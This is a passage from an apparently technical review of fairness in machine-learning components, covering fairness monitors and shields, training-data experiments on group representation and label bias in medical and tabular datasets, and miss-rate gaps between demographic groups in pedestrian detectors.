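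Decisions can also change the population. For instance, a refused loan may damage an applicant's credit record and make the next refusal more likely. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) extends monitoring to systems with this kind of feedback.

More recent work aims to make monitors usable in practice. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *FairMon* that monitoring can support the human oversight that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires, but that existing tools were poorly suited to this. Their tool extends the specification language RTLola with operators for conditional probability, so that an engineer can write a group fairness definition concisely and have the tool track it.

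Monitoring removes the need to guess who will use the system, but it may still require true outcomes. Checking demographic parity takes only a record of each person's group and the decision, while checking equal opportunity also takes the true outcome, which is often unknown. A lender does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a car may keep no record of a pedestrian it failed to detect. Small groups are also a problem, because a group with ten arrivals a month will take years to produce a narrow margin of error.

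Other methods enforce fairness as well as measuring it. For language models, *COFT* (2026) enforces a local form of counterfactual fairness while the model generates its reply, which avoids retraining. For decisions about people, a fairness shield sits between the component and the outcome and can override individual decisions to keep a gap within its limit. Suppose 50 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the component would approve 30 people from one group and 24 from the other, the gap is 12 points, and the shield can reduce it to 10 by approving one more person from the second group. It has to choose that person before it knows who else will apply. The shield can keep the gap within the limit whoever applies, but finding the least disruptive set of overrides again requires an assumed population.

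Overrides reduce individual fairness, because two identical applicants can get different answers if one arrives when the gap is close to its limit. Shields are also of little use for equalising miss rates. A shield could correct a missed pedestrian only if it could reliably detect that pedestrian itself, in which case engineers would use it as the detector.

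## Experiments that change the training data

A certificate describes an already trained component. To learn what would have made it fairer, researchers change the training data, retrain the component and test it again. They can vary how many people the data includes from each group, how accurate the labels are, and how much the other inputs reveal about group membership. Most keep the test data fixed, so any change in the results must come from the training data or from chance.

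### Sex ratios in medical images

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays. They used a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, then repeated the work on a second collection, CheXpert. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The total number of images and the number of cases of each disease stayed the same, so neither could explain a difference in performance. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

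Over 20 random splits of the data, networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Average performance for a sex was significantly lower when it made up 25% of the training data than when it made up 50%. Networks trained on balanced data did about as well for each sex as networks trained on that sex alone, so replacing half of the men's images with women's did not measurably reduce performance for men.

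Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reanalysed the same two collections. Some NIH patients have a single image and one has 184, so a few people can dominate the training. Weng and colleagues therefore kept one image per patient, choosing one that showed disease where possible, and trained networks on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women. The sex ratio still affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but the networks often did better on one sex at every ratio. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), NIH networks did better on men even when all the training images came from women. CheXpert networks showed the reverse pattern.

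Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue hides part of the lungs, which would put women at a disadvantage in both collections. But the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image. They also trained pneumothorax networks on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the networks were trained on, so part of the apparent unfairness came from the test data. Weng and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they list label errors, recording quality and other differences between patients as possible causes.

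In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) tested sex and age separately, using linear programming to select training sets with an exact mix of both attributes from 35,884 lesions, one per patient. Performance gaps between the sexes mostly followed the imbalance in the training data, but the networks did best on younger patients whatever the mix. Raumanns and colleagues also cite earlier results for two other networks. A commercial skin-cancer network was trained mostly on men but showed no significant sex gap, while a network trained on a sex-balanced set of brain scans detected Alzheimer's disease markedly better in women.

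### How much data each group should supply

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the effect of group allocation, the share of a training set that comes from each group. The expected loss (for example, the error rate) for group g is approximately

risk = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The first term is error that only the group's own data can reduce. The second shrinks with data from anybody, and δ remains however much data there is. The constants σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. The learning curve of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, has no middle term, so it leaves out what a component learns about one group from another.

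Suppose that group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, that p = 1, and that σ is the same for both. The total n is fixed, so the way it is divided affects only the first term. If B supplies a share b of the data, that term contributes

(σ²/n) × [0.9/(1 − b) + 0.1/b]

to the population's average risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/(1 − b)² = 0.1/b², so (1 − b)/b = √9 = 3 and b = 0.25. The average is lowest when the small group supplies 25% of the data, two and a half times its share of the population. The next table gives the first term in units of σ²/n:

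| Share of data from B | Group A | Group B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Here a proportional sample and an equal split give the same average error, but group B has five times as much of this error with the proportional sample as with the equal split. An engineer with a requirement for worst-group performance would choose the equal split if the other terms are also the same for both groups.

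In general, each group's best share is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. If σ² is four times as large for group B, its best share rises from 25% to 40%. If σ is equal but p is 0.2, so that extra data help slowly, the best share is 14%, which is close to its share of the population. No single target suits every task, and the engineer has to estimate these constants from data.

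Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets. In each, they fixed the size of the training set and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100%, with ten trials.

| Dataset | Groups | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 (small photographs) | Animals, vehicles | Does it move by air or land? |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Patients aged 55 and over, under 55 | Benign or malignant |
| Goodreads (book reviews) | History, fantasy | The reviewer's rating |
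| Mooc (online courses) | Lower and higher education | Will the student earn a certificate? |
| Adult (census records) | Women, men | High income |

Average loss hardly changed over the middle of the range of allocations, although the losses for each group could change considerably. Average loss rose steeply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs, or when older patients made up less than 20% of the lesion images. A designer can therefore often choose an allocation that serves the worse-off group better with little reduction in overall accuracy.

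The value of a group's own data varied between datasets. Under the fitted curves, doubling the number of animal photographs cuts the group's first term by 28%, compared with 13% for older patients in the lesion data and about 1% for women in the census data. In the three datasets without images, the total amount of data mattered more than the group's share of it. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading too much into the fitted exponents, because quite different parameters can fit the same curve. The exponents also differed between groups, which violates an assumption behind the formula for the best share.

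They then used the formula with a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to predict which allocation would minimise the worse group's loss in a larger dataset. On average, the recommended allocation gave a lower loss for the worse group than either population shares or an equal split, without raising the average loss. But the recommendations depended heavily on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. For a dataset eight times the pilot's size, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82%. A pilot can guide the next round of data collection, but it is a poor basis for planning a much larger dataset.

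The formula also assumes that extra data never hurt. The ISIC collection combines images from several studies. One of them, SONIC, contains only benign lesions and supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. When Rolf and colleagues removed it, AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Reweighting compared with collecting data

Collecting data is expensive, so engineers often keep the dataset they have and give some records more weight. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each record by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the data. If group B makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of the data (10 of 1,000 records), each of its records gets a weight of 10.

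Those ten people then count as 100, but an average over them is still about 3.2 times as uncertain as an average over 100 people. Rolf and colleagues prove a more general result. Every combination of weights and allocation has some target population. Unless the weights are already close to inversely proportional to the standard deviation of each group's loss, another combination has the same target population and less uncertainty. Where a group's weight is too high, the better combination includes more of its members and gives them a lower weight.

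Rolf and colleagues compared importance weighting with ordinary training on all five datasets. On the two image datasets they also tried group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the component to minimise the loss of the worst-off group. This method reduced the groups' losses more than importance weighting did, and with some very unbalanced training sets it also lowered the average loss. Importance weighting made little difference to the random forests trained on the course and census data, and it increased the loss on book reviews. Both methods helped most when one group was very scarce. Their advantage shrank as the allocation approached its best value, which suggests they partly make up for a poor allocation. Reweighting can still help, but a team that can recruit more people from a scarce group will usually gain more by doing so.

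A third option is to add synthetic data to the training set, as in the method *FairGen* (2026) describes for medical images. In one comparison, the method raised performance for men, the lower-scoring group, from 0.71 to 0.74. The gap narrowed mainly because of this gain, not because performance fell for the other group.

### Why a representative training set can be less fair

While Rolf and colleagues asked which allocation gives the lowest loss, Borza, Estornell and colleagues asked which gives the smallest gap between groups in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024). They found that representative training sets rarely gave the smallest gap. They measured representativeness as the distance between the group shares in the data and a target, and used six tabular datasets on law students, loans, intensive care, public salaries, census incomes and crime in US communities.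 In the main experiment, they drew training sets of 2,000 records, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and compared the AUC of each group.

In the intensive-care data, raising a group's share of the training data helped that group or at least did not harm it. But changing the shares could make the two groups' AUC equal only for age. For ethnicity and gender, one group did better at every share. In the census data, changing the shares had little effect except near 0% and 100%.

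Borza and colleagues explain the conflict with a component that reads a single score x. A person in group g is a true case if

x + ε ≥ θ_g

where θ_g is the group's threshold and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ_g. The component has to estimate the threshold from n_g examples. In their proof it does so by averaging, and the average misses the true value by about σ_g × √(2/(πn_g)). Treating the error rate as proportional to this miss, they get an expected gap between groups 0 and 1 of

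√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

which is zero when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². The fair ratio depends on how noisy the groups are and has nothing to do with their shares of the population. In a population split 90 to 10, a proportional sample is fair in this sense only if the larger group is exactly three times as noisy as the smaller one. If the groups are equally noisy, each should supply half of the data. If the larger group is twice as noisy, it should supply 80%, and adding more people from the smaller group in place of those from the larger would widen the gap again. This is consistent with another of their findings, that methods designed to choose data for fairness often oversampled the majority.

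The proof counts only the error in locating the threshold. Noise also causes mistakes when the threshold is exactly right, and the decomposition of error into bias, variance and noise shows that more data cannot remove them. The formula implies that every gap disappears once both samples are large enough, so it cannot explain a gap that persists at almost any share. The argument does show that matching each group's share of the training data to its share of the population should not be expected to produce fairness.

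Borza and colleagues also simulated a study that recruits patients from one hospital at a time, as large medical projects often do. To raise a group's share of the training data, they chose hospitals where that group was common. For ethnicity and gender, raising the share above its level in the test data made the component worse for every group, including the one the change was meant to help. Sampling the same shares directly from the pooled records did not have this effect, so two training sets with identical group shares can produce components of different quality. A likely reason for the decline is that the extra patients came from fewer hospitals, which made the data less varied in other ways.

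Using more flexible models sometimes reduced gaps between groups when changing the shares in the training data did not. On the census data, Borza and colleagues varied the depth of their decision trees from 1 to 8 and the number of training steps from 1 to 500. Greater complexity generally reduced the gap in true-positive rate between men and women, whatever the shares in the training data. It also improved overall accuracy, although AUC fell moderately for the most complex models. These results would be expected if the simpler models could not represent the pattern for one group.

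### Removing people and corrupting labels

Ceccon and colleagues directly compared the main suspected causes of unfairness. They used five tabular and two medical-image datasets, and repeated every experiment ten times. First they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Then they restored the group and relabelled 20%, 80% or all of its positive cases as negative. They left the test data unchanged.

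The table gives the equal opportunity difference for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. This is the gap between groups in the share of true cases found. The last column gives proxy strength, measured by AUC as before. Folktables is a US census survey used to predict employment, Crime covers crime rates in US communities, and Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 photographs of skin conditions.

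| Dataset and protected attribute | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
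| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing people had little effect. The gap grew significantly in only two rows, and Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation in training data. But when a random forest was trained on the census data without any women, the gap between men and women tripled from 0.10 to 0.30, and the share of high-earning women it found fell from 54% to 34%. With 80% of the women removed, it still found 52%. That training data held well over a thousand women, enough for coverage even though women made up a far smaller share of it than of the population.

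In four rows, the gap shrank when the group was removed from the training data, although only the change for marital status was statistically significant. A random forest trained without unmarried people identified 51% of the high earners among them, up from 35% when they were included. This is probably because high incomes are much more common among married people (45%, against 7%), so a component trained only on married people predicts a high income more often for everyone. A smaller gap of this kind does not mean that the component has learned about the missing group.

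Relabelling did far more damage. Changing all of women's positive X-ray labels reduced the share of their true cases that the network detected from 44% to 3%. Changing only 20% of these labels raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, a larger increase than removing every woman from the training data caused.

Much of the difference between datasets comes from the strength of their proxies, the other inputs that reveal a person's group. With strong proxies, the component can learn that positive labels are rare in one group and predict fewer positives only for that group, whereas with weak ones it predicts fewer for everybody. Compas has weak proxies, and relabelling barely changed its gap. But the share of people who did not reoffend that the component correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. A support vector classifier identified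 none of these people in either group, so its gap was exactly zero and it would have seemed perfectly fair to an engineer who looked only at the gap.

Ceccon and colleagues then removed the inputs most closely related to the protected attribute, one at a time. As group membership became harder to predict, wrong labels had less effect on the gap. They also combined the two faults, and suggest that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of the training data may be better for that group. Their evidence is thin. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight rows, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status.

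Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found a similar pattern in mammograms. They trained a network to sort images into dense and non-dense breast tissue, and grouped the images by three makes of scanner, which a network could tell apart perfectly. In one make at a time, they relabelled as non-dense 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. When the affected make supplied 2.7% of the images, its true-positive rate fell from 0.92 to 0.75, while the rates for the other makes hardly changed. When they instead relabelled patients in a randomly chosen third of the images, which no network could identify, any damage was about the same for all patients.

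Stanley and colleagues' experiment also shows that much of the harm can come from the validation data, which engineers use to set the decision threshold. They chose the threshold that gave a 10% false-positive rate. A dense image wrongly labelled non-dense usually gets a high score and so counts as a false positive, which pushes the threshold up. When the affected make supplied 89% of the images, the same network's true-positive rate on that make was 0.90 with clean validation labels and 0.52 with biased ones. A team that can check only some of its labels should therefore start with the data it uses to set thresholds and to test.

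### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues turned their three manipulations into a summary that a developer can compute without any clean data. Their Data Bias Profile contains

- the representation difference, which is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's;
- the separation difference, intended to detect label bias;
- the strength of proxies, as in the last column of the table.

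The separation difference requires a trained component and is the average of two differences. The first is the advantaged group's AUC minus the disadvantaged group's. The second compares how often the component ranks a positive case from one group above a negative case from the other. It is the rate for advantaged positive cases minus the rate for disadvantaged ones. If the AUCs are 0.90 and 0.86, and the rankings across groups are correct 95% and 75% of the time, the two differences are 0.04 and 0.20, and the separation difference is 0.12.

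When Ceccon and colleagues introduced each fault artificially, the number for that fault generally rose and the other two changed little. The profile also helped identify a remedy. Proxies are strong in the census data with marital status as the protected attribute, and deleting the input most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the unfairness. The same step did almost nothing for Folktables, where proxies are weak.

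The representation difference alone would have misled a developer about these datasets. In Folktables, 89% of the people belong to the advantaged group, so the representation difference is 0.78, but the gap between the groups in the share of true cases found is only 0.05. When the census data are grouped by marital status, the two groups are nearly equal in size, but the gap is 0.36, the largest in the original data.

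The profile sets no thresholds for acceptable values, and its label-bias measure barely changed after relabelling in Compas. The measure also relies on the recorded labels, so a high value could mean that the labels are wrong or that the groups really differ. Ceccon and colleagues accept that the numbers alone may not show which. For now, the profile is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding whether a dataset is acceptable.

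### Why the results disagree

The clearest disagreement is between two studies of the same NIH X-rays. Larrazabal and colleagues describe the sex ratio as a cause of biased diagnosis, while Ceccon and colleagues describe the effect of removing women as slight. Their measurements are compatible, however. When Ceccon and colleagues removed women from the training data, the share of true cases their network found fell from 44% to 39% for women and from 46% to 45% for men. Averaged over diseases, that is about 50 more missed cases per 1,000 women with the condition. The effect looks small next to that of relabelling, but a safety engineer would still want to prevent it.

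The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement. Larrazabal and colleagues report AUC for each sex, which shows whether a group is served worse than before. Ceccon and colleagues focus on the gap between groups, which can stay the same while both groups do worse, as in Compas. But AUC depends only on how the component ranks people, so it does not detect a badly placed threshold like the one that caused most of the missed cases in the mammogram experiment.

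Another reason is that groups differ in how their inputs relate to their outcomes. Rolf and colleagues work through a case in which two groups share the same linear pattern except for one constant, so that members of one group always score somewhat higher. The expected squared error for group g is then

σ² × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

where σ² is now the variance of the noise and d is the number of inputs. Everybody's data help to estimate the shared pattern, and only the constant needs data from the group itself. With ten people from the group, its constant adds 10% to the unavoidable error, and with 100 people it adds 1%. Below that the error climbs quickly, and with nobody from the group the component cannot estimate the constant at all. That matches the shape of many of the results on tabular data, where group shares hardly matter until a group has almost vanished.

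The more the pattern differs between groups, the more data each group needs of its own. Borza and colleagues give the example of the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 with almost entirely white participants. Its formula for predicting heart disease was inaccurate for other populations. When researchers kept the same risk factors but estimated their weights from racially diverse groups, predictions were about equally good across racial groups.

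Images probably fall more often into this second category. A census record describes everyone with the same few columns, such as education and working hours, but an image network learns its own features from pixels, and features learned from one group's bodies or skin may not carry over to another's. The fitted curves for animals and vehicles support this, since data from one group contributed almost nothing to performance on the other. The evidence is mixed, because removing people with dark skin from the Fitzpatrick17k training set raised the gap only from 0.09 to 0.11. But dark-skinned patients made up just 14% of that dataset, and the network already performed worse on them before the removal.

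Studies that only compare existing groups can make the link between group size and performance look stronger than it is. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that performance closely followed the make-up of the training data, with worse results for the youngest and oldest patients, who were scarce. But patients from scarce groups may also be harder to diagnose. When Raumanns and colleagues controlled the age mix in skin-lesion data, older patients had worse results whatever their share.

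### What artificial changes leave out

Deleting 80% of a group at random leaves a smaller but typical sample of it. In practice, people are missing for reasons that can make the remaining sample atypical. For example, patients who rarely reach a teaching hospital may be poorer, or sicker by the time they arrive, than patients from the same group who are in the data. The hospital-by-hospital simulation is the only experiment here that comes close to reproducing such gaps, and its results differed from those of random sampling at the same group shares. Random deletion may therefore understate the harm done by real gaps in the data.

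Artificial label errors are also unlike real ones. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled positive cases at random, whereas doctors are more likely to miss mild or unusual ones. Stanley and colleagues tried to be more realistic by leaving labels in the extreme category of dense tissue unchanged. As for label bias in real datasets, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about CheXpert images at similar rates across groups, and concluded that label errors were unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps there. Weng and colleagues found signs that many X-rays marked "no finding" do show disease, especially in the NIH collection. These findings are compatible, because errors can be frequent without being more common in one group. Similar rates of disagreement also do not rule out a mistake that most radiologists share.

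These errors affect the tests as well. A test set that the experimenter leaves unchanged keeps any faults it already had, and Larrazabal, Weng, Ceccon and their respective colleagues all used test data from the NIH collection. Ceccon and colleagues say explicitly that they call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they did not alter them.

Most of the experiments also divide people into two groups, such as men and women or lighter and darker skin, so they provide little evidence about older women with dark skin, for whom training data is likely to run short first.

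A more direct test is to collect new data for a group that a working product serves badly. Rolf and colleagues point out that companies did this after the *Gender Shades* audit of commercial face-analysis systems. Errors fell for the groups concerned, and overall accuracy often rose too. These results are encouraging, but the companies may also have changed their models at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the data.

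## Measured gaps in pedestrian detectors

A pedestrian detector takes an image from a car's camera and returns a box, with a confidence score, around each thing it classifies as a person. Emergency braking for pedestrians relies on these detectors, often together with radar. In *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, IIHS (2026), a US road-safety institute, reports that carmakers now fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. If the detectors miss people in some groups more often, those people may be more likely to be hit.

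### Which measure suits a detector

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) leaves out any measure that needs a group label for each false alarm, because a pedestrian detector's false alarms don't belong to a group. Every person in an image is a true case, so a false alarm is a box around something like a lamp post or a shadow, which has no age, sex or skin tone. This excludes equalized odds, which compares false-positive rates, and predictive parity, which compares precision. A lender, by contrast, can make both false-positive and false-negative errors about members of any group, since applicants include people who will repay and people who won't.

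Demographic parity has no clear meaning here either. It compares how often each group gets the positive output, whether or not its members are true cases, but here every member is a true case. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) note in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* that for pedestrian detection it gives the same number as the equal opportunity difference.

That leaves the miss rate for each group, and the difference between groups in that rate. To count misses, a tester needs a rule for when a box has found a person. The usual one divides the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover:

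IoU = area of overlap / area of union

The person counts as found if this ratio, the "intersection over union", is at least 0.5.

False alarms still matter for the detector as a whole. A detector that put boxes everywhere would miss nobody, but the car would brake constantly. Engineers control this trade-off by setting a confidence threshold, and the system ignores any box that scores below it. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the miss rate from 1.2% to 10.8% for the Cascade R-CNN detector and from 5.9% to 62.0% for a small version of YOLOv12. A miss-rate requirement therefore has to specify the threshold and limit the overall number of false alarms.

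### Why equal miss rates are a poor safety requirement

Suppose detector A misses 20% of adults and 20% of children, while detector B misses 5% of adults and 20% of children. Under a rule that allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points, A passes and B fails, although B is just as good for children and much better for adults. As with the screening component earlier, an engineer could make B pass by degrading it until it missed 15% of adults. Philosophers call this problem with equality the levelling-down objection.

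The problem also arises with real detectors. Li and colleagues tested eight, four built to find many kinds of object and four designed for pedestrians. The table gives miss rates from the final version of their study, for all the children and a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 |
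| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.5 |
| YOLOX | General | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.3% | 44.3% | 30.1 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.4 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.4% | 53.5% | 17.1 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 |

Only MGAN and CSP would pass a rule that limits the gap between child and adult miss rates to 15 points, yet they miss about half of the children. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN miss about a quarter of the children and would be the only detectors to pass a rule that caps every group's miss rate at 30%. Expressing the gap as a ratio makes these better detectors look even worse, since Faster R-CNN misses children five times as often as adults, and CSP only 1.3 times as often.

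The pass mark should be a limit on the miss rate of the worst-served group. This limit gives a manufacturer that meets it for children no reason to reduce misses further, even if its detector misses far fewer adults. A large gap between groups is therefore still a good reason to investigate, because it shows that the technology can achieve a lower miss rate for some pedestrians.

That limit should depend on risk. The expected harm to a group is roughly

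dangerous encounters × chance of a miss × chance that a miss causes serious injury

Suppose adults have 10,000 dangerous encounters with cars that use detector B, which misses 5% of adults and 20% of children, and children have 1,000. If a miss seriously injures an adult 10% of the time and a child 15% of the time, the expected numbers of serious injuries are 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50 adults and 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 30 children. More adults are hurt, but only because they have more dangerous encounters. The risk of serious injury per encounter is 3% for a child and 0.5% for an adult.

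If the highest acceptable risk per encounter is 1%, the miss rate must be below 10% for adults and below about 6.7% for children. Detector B meets the limit for adults but not for children, and detector A meets neither limit. Under these assumptions, a child would still face 1.5 times an adult's risk if the miss rates were equal.

### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) provided early evidence on skin tone in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sorted pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict sunburn. They kept only pedestrians whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because smaller figures were too hard to classify. The test set contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned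 pedestrians.

Average precision combines misses and false alarms in one number. Across eight detectors, it averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones when a box needed an overlap of 0.75 with the labelled box to count. At the usual overlap of 0.5, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A poorly placed box matters much less than a missed person, although it could cause errors in a system that uses the box to estimate distance.

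The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a single model's score could be wrong by 17 points for the darker-skinned group and 8 for the lighter-skinned group. To confirm a gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 4,000 and 12,000 people respectively. They were somewhat reassured to see the same pattern in every model, but all eight models were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so the agreement cannot show that those people were typical.

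The first version of Li and colleagues' study reported that detectors missed 38.58% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of lighter-skinned ones, an average gap of 7.52 percentage points. In the final version (2024), retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average gap is only 0.44 points.

The original gap came entirely from two of the eight detectors. YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 306 of the 789 darker-skinned pedestrians (38.78%), but only 8% and 11% of the lighter-skinned ones. The average gap for the other six was about 0.2 percentage points. In the final version, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss between 2% and 5% of darker-skinned pedestrians, depending on image contrast.

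The miss rates for children also changed between versions for all four general detectors but not for the four pedestrian detectors, which suggests that Li and colleagues ran or scored the general detectors differently the second time. It was already odd that two different detectors missed exactly the same number of people when Faster R-CNN missed only 4% of the same group. The final figure should replace the original one, which gave the first version its title.

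The final result agrees with what Wilson and colleagues found at an overlap of 0.5, but it isn't independent confirmation because Li and colleagues took their 3,513 skin-tone labels from the same project. Both studies therefore cover only people who appear large in the image, and neither shows how well detectors find darker-skinned pedestrians at a distance. Evidence at night is also limited, with only 15 darker-skinned pedestrians in Wilson and colleagues' night-time test images.

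### Children, women and darkness

The gap between children and adults remained after the revision. Li and colleagues labelled the age group of 20,115 pedestrians and the sex of 16,070 in 8,311 images from four datasets (CityPersons, BDD100K, and separate day and night sets from EuroCity Persons). Averaged over the eight detectors, the final miss rates were 43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults.

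The difference of 20.14 between children and adults is in percentage points. It is easy to misread as a relative difference because the abstract of the first version describes a similar figure as accuracy that is "19.67% higher" for adults. In the final figures, detectors missed children 1.8 times as often as adults. The average gap between women and men was 1.19 percentage points.

Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, but that is enough to establish a gap of this size. For Faster R-CNN, the 95% margin on the miss rate for children is about ±3.5 points. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) also found that older detectors performed clearly worse on children, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarise as 1.3 to 1.4 times as many misses.

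Darkness made detection worse for everyone and widened the gaps between groups. In the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, the average gap between women and men was 0.1 percentage points by day and 3.5 at night, and the gap between children and adults grew from 22 points to 27. The final version also reports larger gaps at night. But the night images contained only about 70 children, so one detector's 69% miss rate for children has a margin of error of about ±11 points.

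Li and colleagues' results for rain show how a small sample can make a detector look fair. The average age gap was slightly larger in the rain than in dry weather, at 21.6 points compared with 21.3. But three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rainy images, and the researchers suggest that rain may reduce bias. The gap lost its significance because there were too few children to test it. Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which is what a sample of 20 children would produce.

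### Pose and occlusion

Khoshkdahan and colleagues had far more data because they didn't label people by hand. They used a version of EuroCity Persons in which each pedestrian's joints are already marked, and calculated from the joint positions whether the legs were together and the elbows bent. The dataset also records which way each person faced and which joints were hidden. Their sample contained 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall, from 31 European cities.

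They tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5%, with these gaps:

| Pedestrians missed more often | Compared with | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Both arms fairly straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
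| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| A lower-body joint hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
| An upper-body joint hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden | The same feature visible | 4.7 |

Pose is not a protected attribute, but these gaps matter for safety. A person seen from the side is often crossing the road in front of the car. Parked cars hide the lower body, and more of a child than of an adult. A difference in pose or occlusion could therefore produce a gap between age groups even if the detector responded to children and adults the same way.

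In these tests, detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest average gap. But in the age results, the most accurate detectors had larger gaps than the least accurate ones. An engineer therefore cannot assume that lowering the overall miss rate will narrow every gap or widen every gap.

### Do training data explain the gaps?

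Children are scarce in driving data, making up about 3% of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled. The detectors' training sets may well be similar. Scarcity is therefore a natural explanation for the age gap, but they didn't test it. To check the effect of imbalance, they removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data only. The age gap hardly changed, as we would expect, because the detectors were the same. Testing the explanation would require retraining the detectors on data with more children.

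Li and colleagues favour size as an explanation for the gap. Children had smaller boxes than adults, and missed pedestrians had smaller boxes than detected ones. This does not prove that size is the cause, because children also differ from adults in proportions, clothing and behaviour. A better test would compare children and adults of the same height in pixels. Size would explain the gap if it disappeared in that comparison, but if it remained, a shortage of training examples would be a more likely cause.

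Khoshkdahan and colleagues made a similar comparison for pose by repeating their analysis with only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap kept its direction, and the average pose gaps changed by at most 1.4 points. Size therefore does not explain the pose gaps, although this result is not direct evidence about children.

Even if size explained the whole age gap, children would still be at greater risk. A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If a detector first detects a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres, it will first detect a 1.05-metre child at 30 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 20-metre difference in 1.4 seconds, so it has that much less time to brake for the child.

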